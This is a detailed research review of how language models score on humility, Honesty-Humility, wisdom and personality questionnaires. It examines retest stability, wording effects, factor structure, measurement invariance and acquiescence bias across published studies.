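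When models refused to answer, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, told them to pretend to be human and, if that failed, to pretend "just for the sake of the game". They gave each questionnaire twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and added six other models in June 2024 at a reviewer's request. The human comparison group averaged 3.30 on Honesty-Humility, with a standard deviation of 0.74.

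| Model | Average of both sessions | Difference between sessions | Agreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.91 | 0.2 | .00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.91 | 0.4 | .78 |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 | 0.9 | .01 |
| GPT-4o | 4.54 | 0.2 | .70 |
| Gemini | 4.16 | 0.7 | .04 |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 | 0.1 | .87 |
| Mixtral | 4.47 | 0.9 | .22 |

The differences in the third column follow from the published standard deviations, since two numbers always differ by √2 times their standard deviation. GPT-4 scored about 4.3 in one session and 3.4 in the other, with the same prompt and no update to the model in between. For a human, the higher score would indicate unusual honesty and humility, and the lower would be about average.

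The last column shows whether the items that got high ratings in one session also got them in the other. It can mislead when a model gives almost the same rating to every item. GPT-3 appears from its figures to have got the maximum on all 16 items in one session and lost only three points in total in the other. Its score barely moved, but its agreement is zero because one session had no pattern of higher and lower ratings to reproduce. The last column also can't be compared with retest figures for people. Barua and colleagues cite a typical retest reliability of .88 for HEXACO in humans, close to Llama 3's .87, but the human figure measures how well people keep their rank relative to each other, while Llama 3's measures how well the items keep theirs within one model.

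Bodroža and colleagues interpreted a score only if the two sessions agreed well enough, and called it different from the human average only if it was more than one standard deviation away, which here means above 4.04. Five of the seven models averaged above that, but only GPT-4o and Llama 3 also agreed well enough between sessions. The general impression that models score high on Honesty-Humility is probably right for that generation, but these results are weak evidence for it because they come from only two models, both of which were pretending to be human.

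Recent studies use HEXACO for other purposes and add little to this record. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave the 100 items to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 while they played assigned characters. Plisiecki and colleagues included HEXACO among their 45 questionnaires, but weighted the items by patterns in the models' answers instead of calculating the usual trait scores. Only 31 of their 50 models gave a usable answer to every HEXACO item, so missing answers are still a problem with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave open-weight models the 16 Honesty-Humility items, one per request, to compare the answers with choices in concrete scenarios.

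*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) tests whether a person's HEXACO profile can be recovered from a life story that a model wrote based on that profile. It lists low Honesty-Humility among the traits furthest from models' default responses after post-training. This is consistent with the older scores, but it doesn't give a score for any current model.

### No scores on a wisdom scale

No published study seems to report a language model's scores on Ardelt's, Webster's or the San Diego scale. The closest by title is a 2024 essay by Rodriguez and Kannan, in *Exploring artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing wisdom*, subtitled as a comparative analysis using Webster's and Ardelt's scales. They argue that AI does well on most dimensions of each scale, but they give no items to any system and report no scores. For instance, they write that AI excels in Webster's "experience" dimension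 because it can analyse vast datasets, but Webster's items for that dimension are about events in the respondent's own life.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports 44 complete runs of a questionnaire made of ethical dilemmas, across nine model families. The average score for "Practical Wisdom" was 90.4 out of 100, the highest of five virtues, followed by truthfulness at 82.3, with temperance last at 76.9. The model families differed less on practical wisdom than on courage, temperance or justice. Choosing well in a dilemma may be a better sign of wisdom than agreeing with flattering statements about oneself. But this is a new questionnaire for comparing models, and a 90 on it can't substitute for a score on Ardelt's or Webster's scale, where researchers at least know how people answer.

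The gap may be partly deliberate. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) argues that wisdom is hard to test because it depends on the details of a situation and on how someone reaches a decision, not just on the outcome. It recommends starting from the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, with new and more detailed scenarios, and having raters score the reasoning. A researcher who accepts this argument has little reason to give a model a self-report wisdom scale.

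### Repeating and rewording the questions

Because there is only one study and one version of the scale, evidence on whether humility scores are stable has to come from other questionnaires. These are mainly general personality inventories, with some on political views and on confidence in one's own abilities. They can show what kinds of change affect a model's answers, but not how far a humility score would move.

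How consistent scores are across repeated runs depends on the model and the questionnaire. Bodroža and colleagues mention two earlier studies that gave models a Big Five questionnaire several times and found little variation in the scores. In their own study, most models also answered a Big Five inventory consistently but were much less consistent on HEXACO. They think this may be because HEXACO items concern specific everyday experiences, as in "I clean my office or home quite frequently", so a model has to improvise. If they are right, consistent results on the Big Five don't necessarily carry over to Honesty-Humility. Intellectual humility items should be less affected because they concern opinions, which a model can at least produce, but Webster's wisdom items refer to many specific experiences.

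Repeating a prompt word for word is the mildest test of consistency. A stricter test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model's answers stay consistent. A model that strongly agrees with an item from Leary's scale would be consistent if it answered as follows.

| Version | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", 1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree | 5 |
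| Same statement, 1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree | 1 |
| Same statement, A = strongly disagree, E = strongly agree | E |
| "Some of the things I believe could be mistaken", original numbering | 5 |
| "I do not accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", original numbering | 1 |

A model that answers 5 to both of the first two versions is choosing a digit regardless of what it means. Its score would be 5 with the usual numbering and 1 with the reversed numbering. A researcher who averaged the two would get 3 and might report moderate humility, although the model had expressed no consistent view. It is therefore better to report the score for each version than only the average.

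Liu and colleagues cite work by Shu, Huang, Tosato and others as evidence that models' personality scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the labels and order of the answers, the order of the questions and the preceding conversation. Plisiecki and colleagues cite findings that scores on a political questionnaire also shifted substantially with the wording of the prompt. According to Bodroža and colleagues, however, Hartmann's group found in 2023 that ChatGPT's political leanings stayed the same when the researchers changed the language, formality or order of the prompts. A strong political leaning may survive changes that would alter a model's rating of "I am an ordinary person who is no better than others", where the model has less basis for its answer.

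Negation is a harder test than reordering because the model has to process the meaning of the statement. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes a test in which a model rates its confidence, from 0 to 100, in six statements about what it can do. A parallel version replaces "can" with "cannot", and the two scores should add up to 100, such as 80 and 20.

Many humility items are hard to negate because they are about possibility. A sensible person would agree with both "My beliefs may be wrong" and "My beliefs may not be wrong." A researcher who treated these as opposites would record a model that agreed with both as contradicting itself, even though its answers were consistent. "My beliefs cannot be wrong" is a real opposite of the first statement, but it is so extreme that almost any respondent would reject it, humble or not.

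Translation changes the wording of every item at once. Bodroža and colleagues report that Pellert and colleagues tested several models of an older type and found that their scores were very similar in English but varied considerably across languages. Current models handle other languages far better, so the effect may be smaller now. It still matters for anyone comparing a model with Polish clinicians, because the choice between testing the model in Polish or in English could change its score.

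Whether a model sees a questionnaire's items together or separately doesn't seem to affect its ratings much. *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Jackson, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini: all ten items in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, and each in a new session. The ratings didn't differ significantly between formats for any model. With only ten items, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

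In a pilot with 50 participants' profiles, *Stories of Your Life as Others* found that a model recovered the profiles slightly better when it answered all 60 items of the short HEXACO in one request than when it answered them in batches of about ten (correlations of .75 and .71). The paper attributes the difference to context, since a model that sees all the items can make its answers consistent with each other. This consistency helps when the model is describing an assigned person, but it could also make a self-description look more coherent than it is.

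### Stable scores that follow the conversation

The most thorough check of repeated answers also shows that stable answers can mean little. Jackson and colleagues gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which measures belief in one's ability to cope with difficulties. Respondents rate ten statements, including one about being able to solve most problems with enough effort, from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40. People average about 29.6. The models answered under four conditions: with no task beforehand, after three maths questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts.

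The researchers tested ten models on ten items under four conditions, running each of the 400 combinations three times. In 380 combinations, or 95 percent, the model gave the same rating every time. Shuffling the items left the total unchanged in 39 of 40 cases. Cronbach's alpha across the models ranged from .79 to .92. These results are very good by the usual standards for human questionnaires.

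The totals themselves are harder to make sense of. These are the figures for five of the ten models.

| Model | No task | After maths | After common-sense questions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |

Qwen3-30B gave every statement the lowest rating when it had no task, but scored 30 after three maths questions. Someone who tested it only without a task would have concluded that it had no confidence in itself, and repeating the test would have seemed to confirm this. Qwen3-4B's score instead fell after maths, from 29 to 19.

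The totals did not reflect ability either. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, yet after the maths questions Grok 4 rated itself 31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated itself 18. These tasks were too easy to show whether more confident models are also more capable. The summaries were harder, and some of the models with high self-ratings wrote the weaker ones. Jackson and colleagues also read the models' explanations of their ratings. Explanations of high ratings tended to be assertive and human-like, while those of low ratings tended to include cautious reminders that the respondent was an AI. The scale may therefore have measured a way of talking more than confidence in any ability.

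A follow-up question could also change the score. The researchers asked the models whether they were sure of their ratings and kept asking until a model said that it was. Most totals changed little or not at all, but after being asked three times, Gemma 3 27B lowered one of its totals from 21 to 10, the minimum. Intellectual humility means being willing to revise a view for a reason, and "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so this drop doesn't show humility.

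A model might give the same answer every time because it always chooses the highest number, begins with the same disclaimer, or applies a rule such as "an AI should sound modest". Repeating a prompt only checks whether the answer stays the same, not why. Low repeatability is more informative. If GPT-4's Honesty-Humility score can change by 0.9 in five days, one session isn't enough to describe GPT-4, whatever the questionnaire measures.

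The self-efficacy results only partly carry over to humility. Both kinds of scale ask for self-ratings, and "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" is close to a statement of confidence, so a few maths questions could plausibly change a model's answer to it. The answer to "I am willing to hear others out" may be steadier, because that item has less to do with success at a task.

These shifts also help in judging the gap that Wodziński and colleagues found between models and clinicians, which was 12.4 points over nine statements, or about 1.4 steps per statement on a five-point scale. That is more than GPT-4's shift of 0.9 and less than Qwen3-30B's shift of 2.0 on a four-point scale, so rewording could shift one model by this much. But to close the gap, the seven models would have to drop by that much on average, which is unlikely from wording alone. Ranking the seven models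 is much riskier, because a change of one step on two statements would move a model by two points, as much as the standard deviation of the whole group.

Rewording a questionnaire can't rule out a habit that affects every version equally. Plisiecki and colleagues found signs of such a habit in 50 models. They gave each model one score per questionnaire and looked for patterns across all 45 questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47 percent of the differences between models. It correlated at .93 with the HEXACO score and about as strongly with scores for mindfulness, empathy and difficulty in regulating emotions, which are different traits in people. A model's HEXACO score could therefore stay the same through every change of wording, order and language and still mostly reflect how the model answers questions about itself in general.

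## Whether a model's answers form the trait the scale was built for

Psychologists infer that people have a trait called Honesty-Humility because those who wouldn't flatter a boss also tend not to want luxuries or special treatment. People's answers to these items are correlated, so averaging them makes sense. If a model's answers don't follow this pattern, a researcher can still calculate an average, but it doesn't measure the trait, even if it is stable.

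No one seems to have tested whether a model's answers form the intended trait on an intellectual humility or wisdom scale. The evidence comes from the HEXACO inventory, which includes Honesty-Humility, and from Big Five inventories. The statistical method is the same for any questionnaire, but results may differ for humility and wisdom scales because the HEXACO and Big Five inventories cover habits and feelings more than opinions.

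### How an answer depends on a trait

Factor analysis assumes that a trait influences answers in a simple way, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for tests made specially for AI, write as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ · ξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, and ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, where zero is the average. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer from an average respondent. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. If an item about hearing opponents out has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.6, the expected answer is 4.1 for a respondent one unit above average and 2.9 for a respondent one unit below.

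Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers use factor analysis to estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. If the answers are standardised and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between two items that depend on the same trait equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of .6 and .5 give a correlation of .30.

An exploratory factor analysis lets any item load on any factor and shows which items load on the same one. A confirmatory analysis fixes the pattern in advance, for example by letting the ten Honesty-Humility items load on only one factor, and tests how well that pattern reproduces the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least .95, and the RMSEA, which should be at most .06.

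*Position* gives the example of a Big Five item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In 470 people, the item loaded .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36 percent of the differences in their answers (.60 squared). In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or about 6 percent. The item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (.24) and conscientiousness (−.21), so a high rating from GPT-4 was weak evidence of open-mindedness in particular. Another 18 of the inventory's 60 items had to be excluded because GPT-4 gave each one the same answer in every run.

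### When equal scores mean different things

To compare models with people, a researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give any particular set of answers. Formally, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait level, and g is the group (people or models).

Psychologists test in steps whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in two groups. Configural invariance means that the same items load on the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and the strictest form adds equal error variances. The example below uses an invented humility item and a trait scale on which 0 is the human average.

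| Group | Intercept | Loading | Trait level that gives an answer of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 0.50 | +2 |
| Models, if only the loading matches | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Models, if neither matches | 4.5 | 0.25 | −2 |

A person who answers 4.0 is unusually humble. In the second row, a model that gives the same answer is only as humble as the average person. Differences between models keep their usual meaning, since half a point is one unit of humility for both people and models. In the third row, a model that answers 4.0 is far less humble than the average person, and a half-point difference between two models means two units of humility.

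The same reasoning applies to the gap of 1.37 points per statement that Wodziński and colleagues found between models and clinicians. If the models' intercepts were higher by that amount, perhaps because post-training had made their tone more agreeable, the gap would appear even if both groups were equally humble. The study can't rule this out, because seven models are too few for a factor analysis of nine statements.

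Researchers disagree about how much invariance to require. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales, before anyone interprets a difference between averages. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, points out that the human values index it is based on isn't invariant across countries either, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict requirements. It would be unfair to hold models to a stricter standard than psychologists apply to people from different countries. But the models in the studies below failed the earlier configural step, which requires the items to group in the same way.

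### Honesty-Humility in three GPT models

The most direct evidence on a humility trait comes from Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. They recruited 401 people, chosen to represent the UK population, and kept the 365 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 401 times each, at random temperatures between 0 and 1, and got 399, 387 and 401 usable runs respectively. All three models are now long out of date, so what the results show about these particular models is mainly of historical interest.

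In each run, the model answered two questionnaires given in a single prompt: the 60-item HEXACO and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", rated from 1 to 6. In people, high Honesty-Humility on the HEXACO goes with low scores on all four dark traits measured by the second scale.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
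| Average Honesty-Humility (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.60 | 4.63 | 4.46 |
| Average sadistic cruelty (1–6) | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| *Correlation of Honesty-Humility with:* | | | | |
| Sadistic cruelty | −.33 | +.40 | −.22 | undefined |
| Successful psychopathy | −.57 | +.41 | −.24 | −.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −.50 | +.41 | −.22 | −.13 |
| Entitlement rage | −.37 | +.41 | −.23 | −.11 |

GPT-4's total scores are weaker evidence that the questionnaires are valid than they seem. The model scored very high on humility and very low on cruelty, and the two scores were negatively correlated, as they should be, at −.22, which doesn't differ significantly from the human −.33. Peereboom and colleagues stress that a researcher who had stopped at these totals would have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4 and invalid only for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 averaged between 1.01 and 1.07 on the four dark traits,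 so nearly every run gave nearly every dark statement the lowest rating, and the correlations depend on the few higher ratings.

The factor analyses went much worse. GPT-4 Turbo had given some items the same answer in all 401 runs, which made any analysis impossible. For the other two models, the dark items failed a preliminary check for suitability for factor analysis. On HEXACO, the expected six-factor pattern fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI .75, RMSEA .07). For GPT-3.5, the software estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution.

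Peereboom and colleagues interpret the failed check on the dark items as a sign that no trait underlies them. For GPT-3.5, the published figures suggest a simpler explanation. Its averages on the four dark traits were all between 1.68 and 1.70, with standard deviations of 1.66 or 1.67. The largest standard deviation possible with an average of 1.68 on this 1-to-6 scale is √(0.68 × 4.32), or 1.71. Nearly every run must therefore have answered either almost all 1s or almost all 6s, with about one run in seven choosing 6. The prompt's example of a correctly formatted answer used the code for a 6, so those runs may have copied it. This would explain why GPT-3.5 seemed crueller than people and why its four correlations with Honesty-Humility are nearly identical.

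The exploratory analyses of HEXACO did not set in advance which items belonged together. In people, the items mostly grouped by trait, with one extra factor. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, regardless of their content. For example, the items about being bored by art galleries and being willing to steal a million dollars belong to different traits in people and have little in common except reverse scoring. GPT-4's answers did contain two small factors made up only of related items, one from Honesty-Humility and one from Emotionality, so the human structure wasn't entirely missing. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis with 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible structure.

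### Big Five answers without five factors

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found much the same with a 60-item Big Five inventory in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are also obsolete. With a plain prompt, the GPT models hardly varied their answers, even at a temperature of 1, so the researchers had each model play 100 characters, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In another version, they used no characters and set the first answer at random to vary the rest of the conversation.

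People's answers to this inventory form five clear blocks of items, one for each trait. No model's answers formed these blocks in any version. The table shows the results for the version in which a model answered all the items in one conversation, in character. Its last three columns give the comparative fit index (CFI) for three confirmatory patterns.

| | Alpha | One factor for each trait | Three sub-traits for each trait | All five traits together |
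|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |

The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. The simplest pattern fitted GPT-4's answers as well as people's. Dividing each trait into sub-traits, as the inventory's designers intended, improved the fit for people and worsened it for GPT-4. When the researchers also allowed for acquiescence, the fit for the human data was acceptable or nearly acceptable, but no model's data produced a solution.

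Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit in two of the three patterns. Items can correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait, and those correlations also raise alpha. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that a high alpha means nothing unless the factor model fits.

Neither of these studies got as far as a formal test of invariance, which requires a pattern that fits each group separately. *A validity-guided workflow* calls a collapsed structure a strong sign that even configural invariance may fail, but adds that the cause may be an unsuitable method rather than a missing trait. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review that mostly lists failures like these, gives some support to the idea that the method is at fault. It describes a study that inferred models' values from their free text instead of their ratings and largely recovered the structure that psychologists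 expect. Perhaps a humility trait would also be easier to find in what models write than in their ratings.

### The case for validity

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the personality scores of larger models with post-training can be reliable and valid. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. It covers 18 models, the newest of them GPT-4o, and two Big Five questionnaires with 300 and 44 items. To count as valid, a model's scores had to pass four checks:

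- Alpha and two similar indices had to be at least .70.
- Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at .60 or more.
- These correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average.
- The scores had to relate to 11 other questionnaire scales as they do in people, for example with lower aggression at higher agreeableness.

GPT-4o did very well, with alphas between .95 and .97 and an average correlation of .90 between scores for the same trait, compared with .42 for different traits. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored .00 on the second check before post-training and .80 after it. Models acquire most of whatever these checks measure during post-training.

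The correlations require respondents who differ, so Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to create the differences. They made 1,250 prompts by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the response scale, and told the model to match its answers to the description. One describes a 32-year-old who lives with their parents, plays video games all day and eats takeaways. They used the same 1,250 combinations for every questionnaire.

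Suppose GPT-4o rates the video-game player low on extraversion in both the long questionnaire and the short one, and rates a guitarist in a local band high in both. Many such pairs of scores produce a correlation of .90. This shows that GPT-4o can portray a character consistently, with habits that go together in people. It could do this without having any traits of its own, just as an actor can play a humble man one night and an arrogant one the next. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic", which fits this reading. Their result supports using questionnaires to check how well a model plays a character, but it provides little evidence about a score from a plain prompt.

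The study's test of behaviour also used persona prompts. Four models wrote social media posts in character, and a program estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated at .67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. But these prompts named the traits outright, with phrases such as "extremely talkative", so the same instructions shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers.

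Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on factor analysis. They weren't building a new questionnaire, the repeated descriptions didn't supply enough random variation between individuals, and the other checks made it unnecessary. The first reason doesn't address Peereboom and colleagues' point that a structure found in people may not exist in models. The second is sound, but it also weakens the study's other results. If 50 descriptions, each used 25 times, vary too little for correlations between items, it is hard to see why they vary enough for correlations between scales. As for the third, two questionnaires that agree must have something in common, but in this study that could be the character described.

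They did run an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". Over 72 percent of the items loaded on the expected factor in GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, but fewer than 45 percent did in the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in Mixtral. Scores based on GPT-4o's own factors correlated with the usual scores at .90 for openness but only .41 for extraversion. The structure is much closer to the human one than in the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the match is still incomplete.

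### One respondent or many

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a respondent. *Position* lists as an open problem whether to treat a model as an individual, a population or something else.

| Respondents | What makes their answers differ | What the correlations can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | chance, and earlier answers in the same run | which of the model's answers vary together |
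| Characters played by one model | the descriptions | whether the model knows which traits go together in people |
| Different models | their training and size | which answers distinguish one model from another |

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and each run as one member drawn from it. On this view, their factor analyses are legitimate, and the failures are evidence against the questionnaires. But the average of 4.63 then describes the typical member of a population. "GPT-4 is humble" is then a generalization like "the Dutch are tall", and the member a given user encounters may differ from the average.

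If a model is one individual, Peereboom and colleagues had three respondents who each took the test about 400 times. Psychologists wouldn't expect to find the six HEXACO traits in the variation in one person's answers, so the failed analyses wouldn't show that the traits are missing. The researchers accept this but argue that Honesty-Humility and cruelty should still be negatively correlated. That doesn't follow, because a correlation between individuals can have the opposite sign within each one. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, yet each person makes more mistakes when typing faster. GPT-3.5's correlation of +.40 would therefore prove little even if the runs hadn't split into 1s and 6s.

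When playing characters, newer models reproduce a questionnaire's structure better than the models Sühr and colleagues tested in 2023. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that answer as particular people would. With four recent models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, "is talkative", "is reserved" and "has an assertive personality" all fell into one group, and each stayed there in at least 99 percent of resamples. The item groups missing in 2023 may therefore have been missing because the models were weaker or the descriptions less detailed. A current model could probably also reproduce the structure of a humility scale if it played enough different people.

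The claim that a particular model is humble is about the model itself, compared with other models or with people. This claim best fits the third row of the table and is the hardest to study, because there are few models and many are related. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, at temperature zero. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Before the reversed items were recoded, the averages of the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −.82 across 20,993 people and at +.68 across the models. Results were similar for the other four traits, with correlations between +.61 and +.81 across the models. Models that gave higher numbers to one kind of item also tended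 to give higher numbers to its opposite, so the differences between models' answers mostly can't be differences in the trait.

This is the best recent replication of the earlier failures, though its evidence is stronger for small models than for leading ones. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, but Meyer and colleagues consider ten too few for firm conclusions.

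Models differ from each other in systematic ways. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered each item 30 times, and Contreras weighted the runs so that every model counted as one respondent. Half of the runs produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in the other half and when Contreras used only each model's average answers. None matched a Big Five trait. The evidence for these factors is that they recurred, since they fitted poorly in a confirmatory analysis (CFI .65).

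Contreras included items about hedging, the closest the set comes to intellectual humility, but no separate factor for it appeared. Withholding judgment is part of deference, while being confident and opinionated is part of boldness, so what looks like one trait in people might be two in models, and a model could be high on both. The study also included short scenarios on the same topics as the ratings, but the scenarios and ratings ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −.07). When GPT-4o was playing characters, its two questionnaires agreed at .90. Both of those questionnaires used ratings, so their formats were more alike, but the contrast is still what one would expect if playing characters had produced most of the agreement.

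### How a humility scale could pass by accident

A study that gave a humility scale to dozens of current models would fill a gap, but the scale's design could make the result look better than it is. The Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale has all its reversed items in the subscales on lack of overconfidence and independence of ego. If models' answers to reversed items group separately from their other answers, as they did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the analysis will separate these two subscales from those on openness and respect. This split would look like part of the structure Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse found in people, even though only the scoring direction had caused it.

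The six-item scale by Leary and colleagues has no reversed items, so its answers may form a single factor for any reason that raises or lowers all of them, including the general tendency that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires. Comparing the loadings with human ones may not reveal the problem. The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's φ:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two groups, and researchers commonly treat a φ of .95 or more as equivalence. Suppose the six loadings are .8, .7, .7, .6, .6 and .5 in people, and .5, .6, .6, .7, .7 and .8 in models. The items most closely related to humility in people are the least related to it in models, yet φ is .96. When all the loadings are positive and moderately large, φ is almost certain to be high. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey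 respondents in Lithuania, guards against this by comparing φ with the values obtained when the items are shuffled.

A researcher could add a few items to the longer scale, such as "I stay calm when someone contradicts my most important beliefs" for the subscale on independence of ego, where all the existing items are reversed. If models' answers to the new items correlate with their recoded answers to the rest of that subscale, the answers depend on what the items mean. If they correlate with answers to the openness items instead, the supposed subscales only reflect which way the statements are worded.

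## Desirable answers, automatic agreement and denial of inner life

Comparing ordinary and reversed items shows whether a model responds to what a statement means or only to how it is worded. It doesn't show why a model picks the humble answer to both kinds. The model may be humble, it may choose whatever looks good, or post-training may have taught it a fixed way of talking about itself, such as denying that it has feelings.

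No study of these tendencies seems to have used an intellectual humility or wisdom scale. The evidence comes mostly from Big Five inventories and one large collection of questionnaires that includes HEXACO. How well it applies to humility and wisdom scales depends on their items. Humility items probably encourage flattering answers at least as much as Big Five items do, because nearly everyone admires the qualities they describe.

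### What reversed items catch

Take a humility scale with six items, three of them reversed, rated from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Ordinary items | Reversed items, as answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 |
| Always picks the admirable answer | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 |
| Is very humble and says so accurately | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 |

Recoding turns each 4 on a reversed item into a 2, so the respondent who agrees with everything scores at the midpoint. The other two respondents give identical answers, so they get the same score under any scoring rule.

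The formulas that Meyer and colleagues use to separate a trait from a response habit make the same point. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reversed ones before recoding, then on a five-point scale

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2  and  bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A respondent who always answers 4 gets a trait score of 3 and a bias score of 1. One who always picks the admirable answer gets a trait score of 5 and a bias score of 0, so the method counts self-flattering answers as part of the trait. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this.

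Psychologists have questionnaires for detecting answers that flatter the respondent, but these overlap with humility scales. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes the item "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" from the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale of 1960. Agreeing counts as a sign of self-flattery, since hardly anyone is always willing, but agreeing with nearly the same statement on a humility scale would raise the respondent's score.

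### Automatic agreement

Sühr and colleagues measured automatic agreement using a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. Their index is the average score on the ordinary items minus the average score on the recoded reversed items, or F + R − 6, which is twice the bias in the formula above. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 percent of people, which is not a statistically significant difference. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, also notes that models often affirm both an item and its opposite.

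These models are old, but Meyer and colleagues found a related problem in 56 newer ones. If ρ is the correlation between F and R across respondents, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of those between models. Across the Big Five, the shares were 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so "agreement" isn't quite the right word for this bias. Among the ten proprietary models, the typical bias was the same as in people for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

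The same study shows how such a bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 self-report scales and behavioural tasks, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reversed items rose (r = −.95). Cronbach's alpha reached .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but was around zero or below on balanced ones. The six-item humility scale by Leary and colleagues has no reversed items, so it would probably show a high alpha across models even if they had no humility to measure.

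*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) seems to contradict the evidence of automatic agreement. Braun asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed that a clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement.

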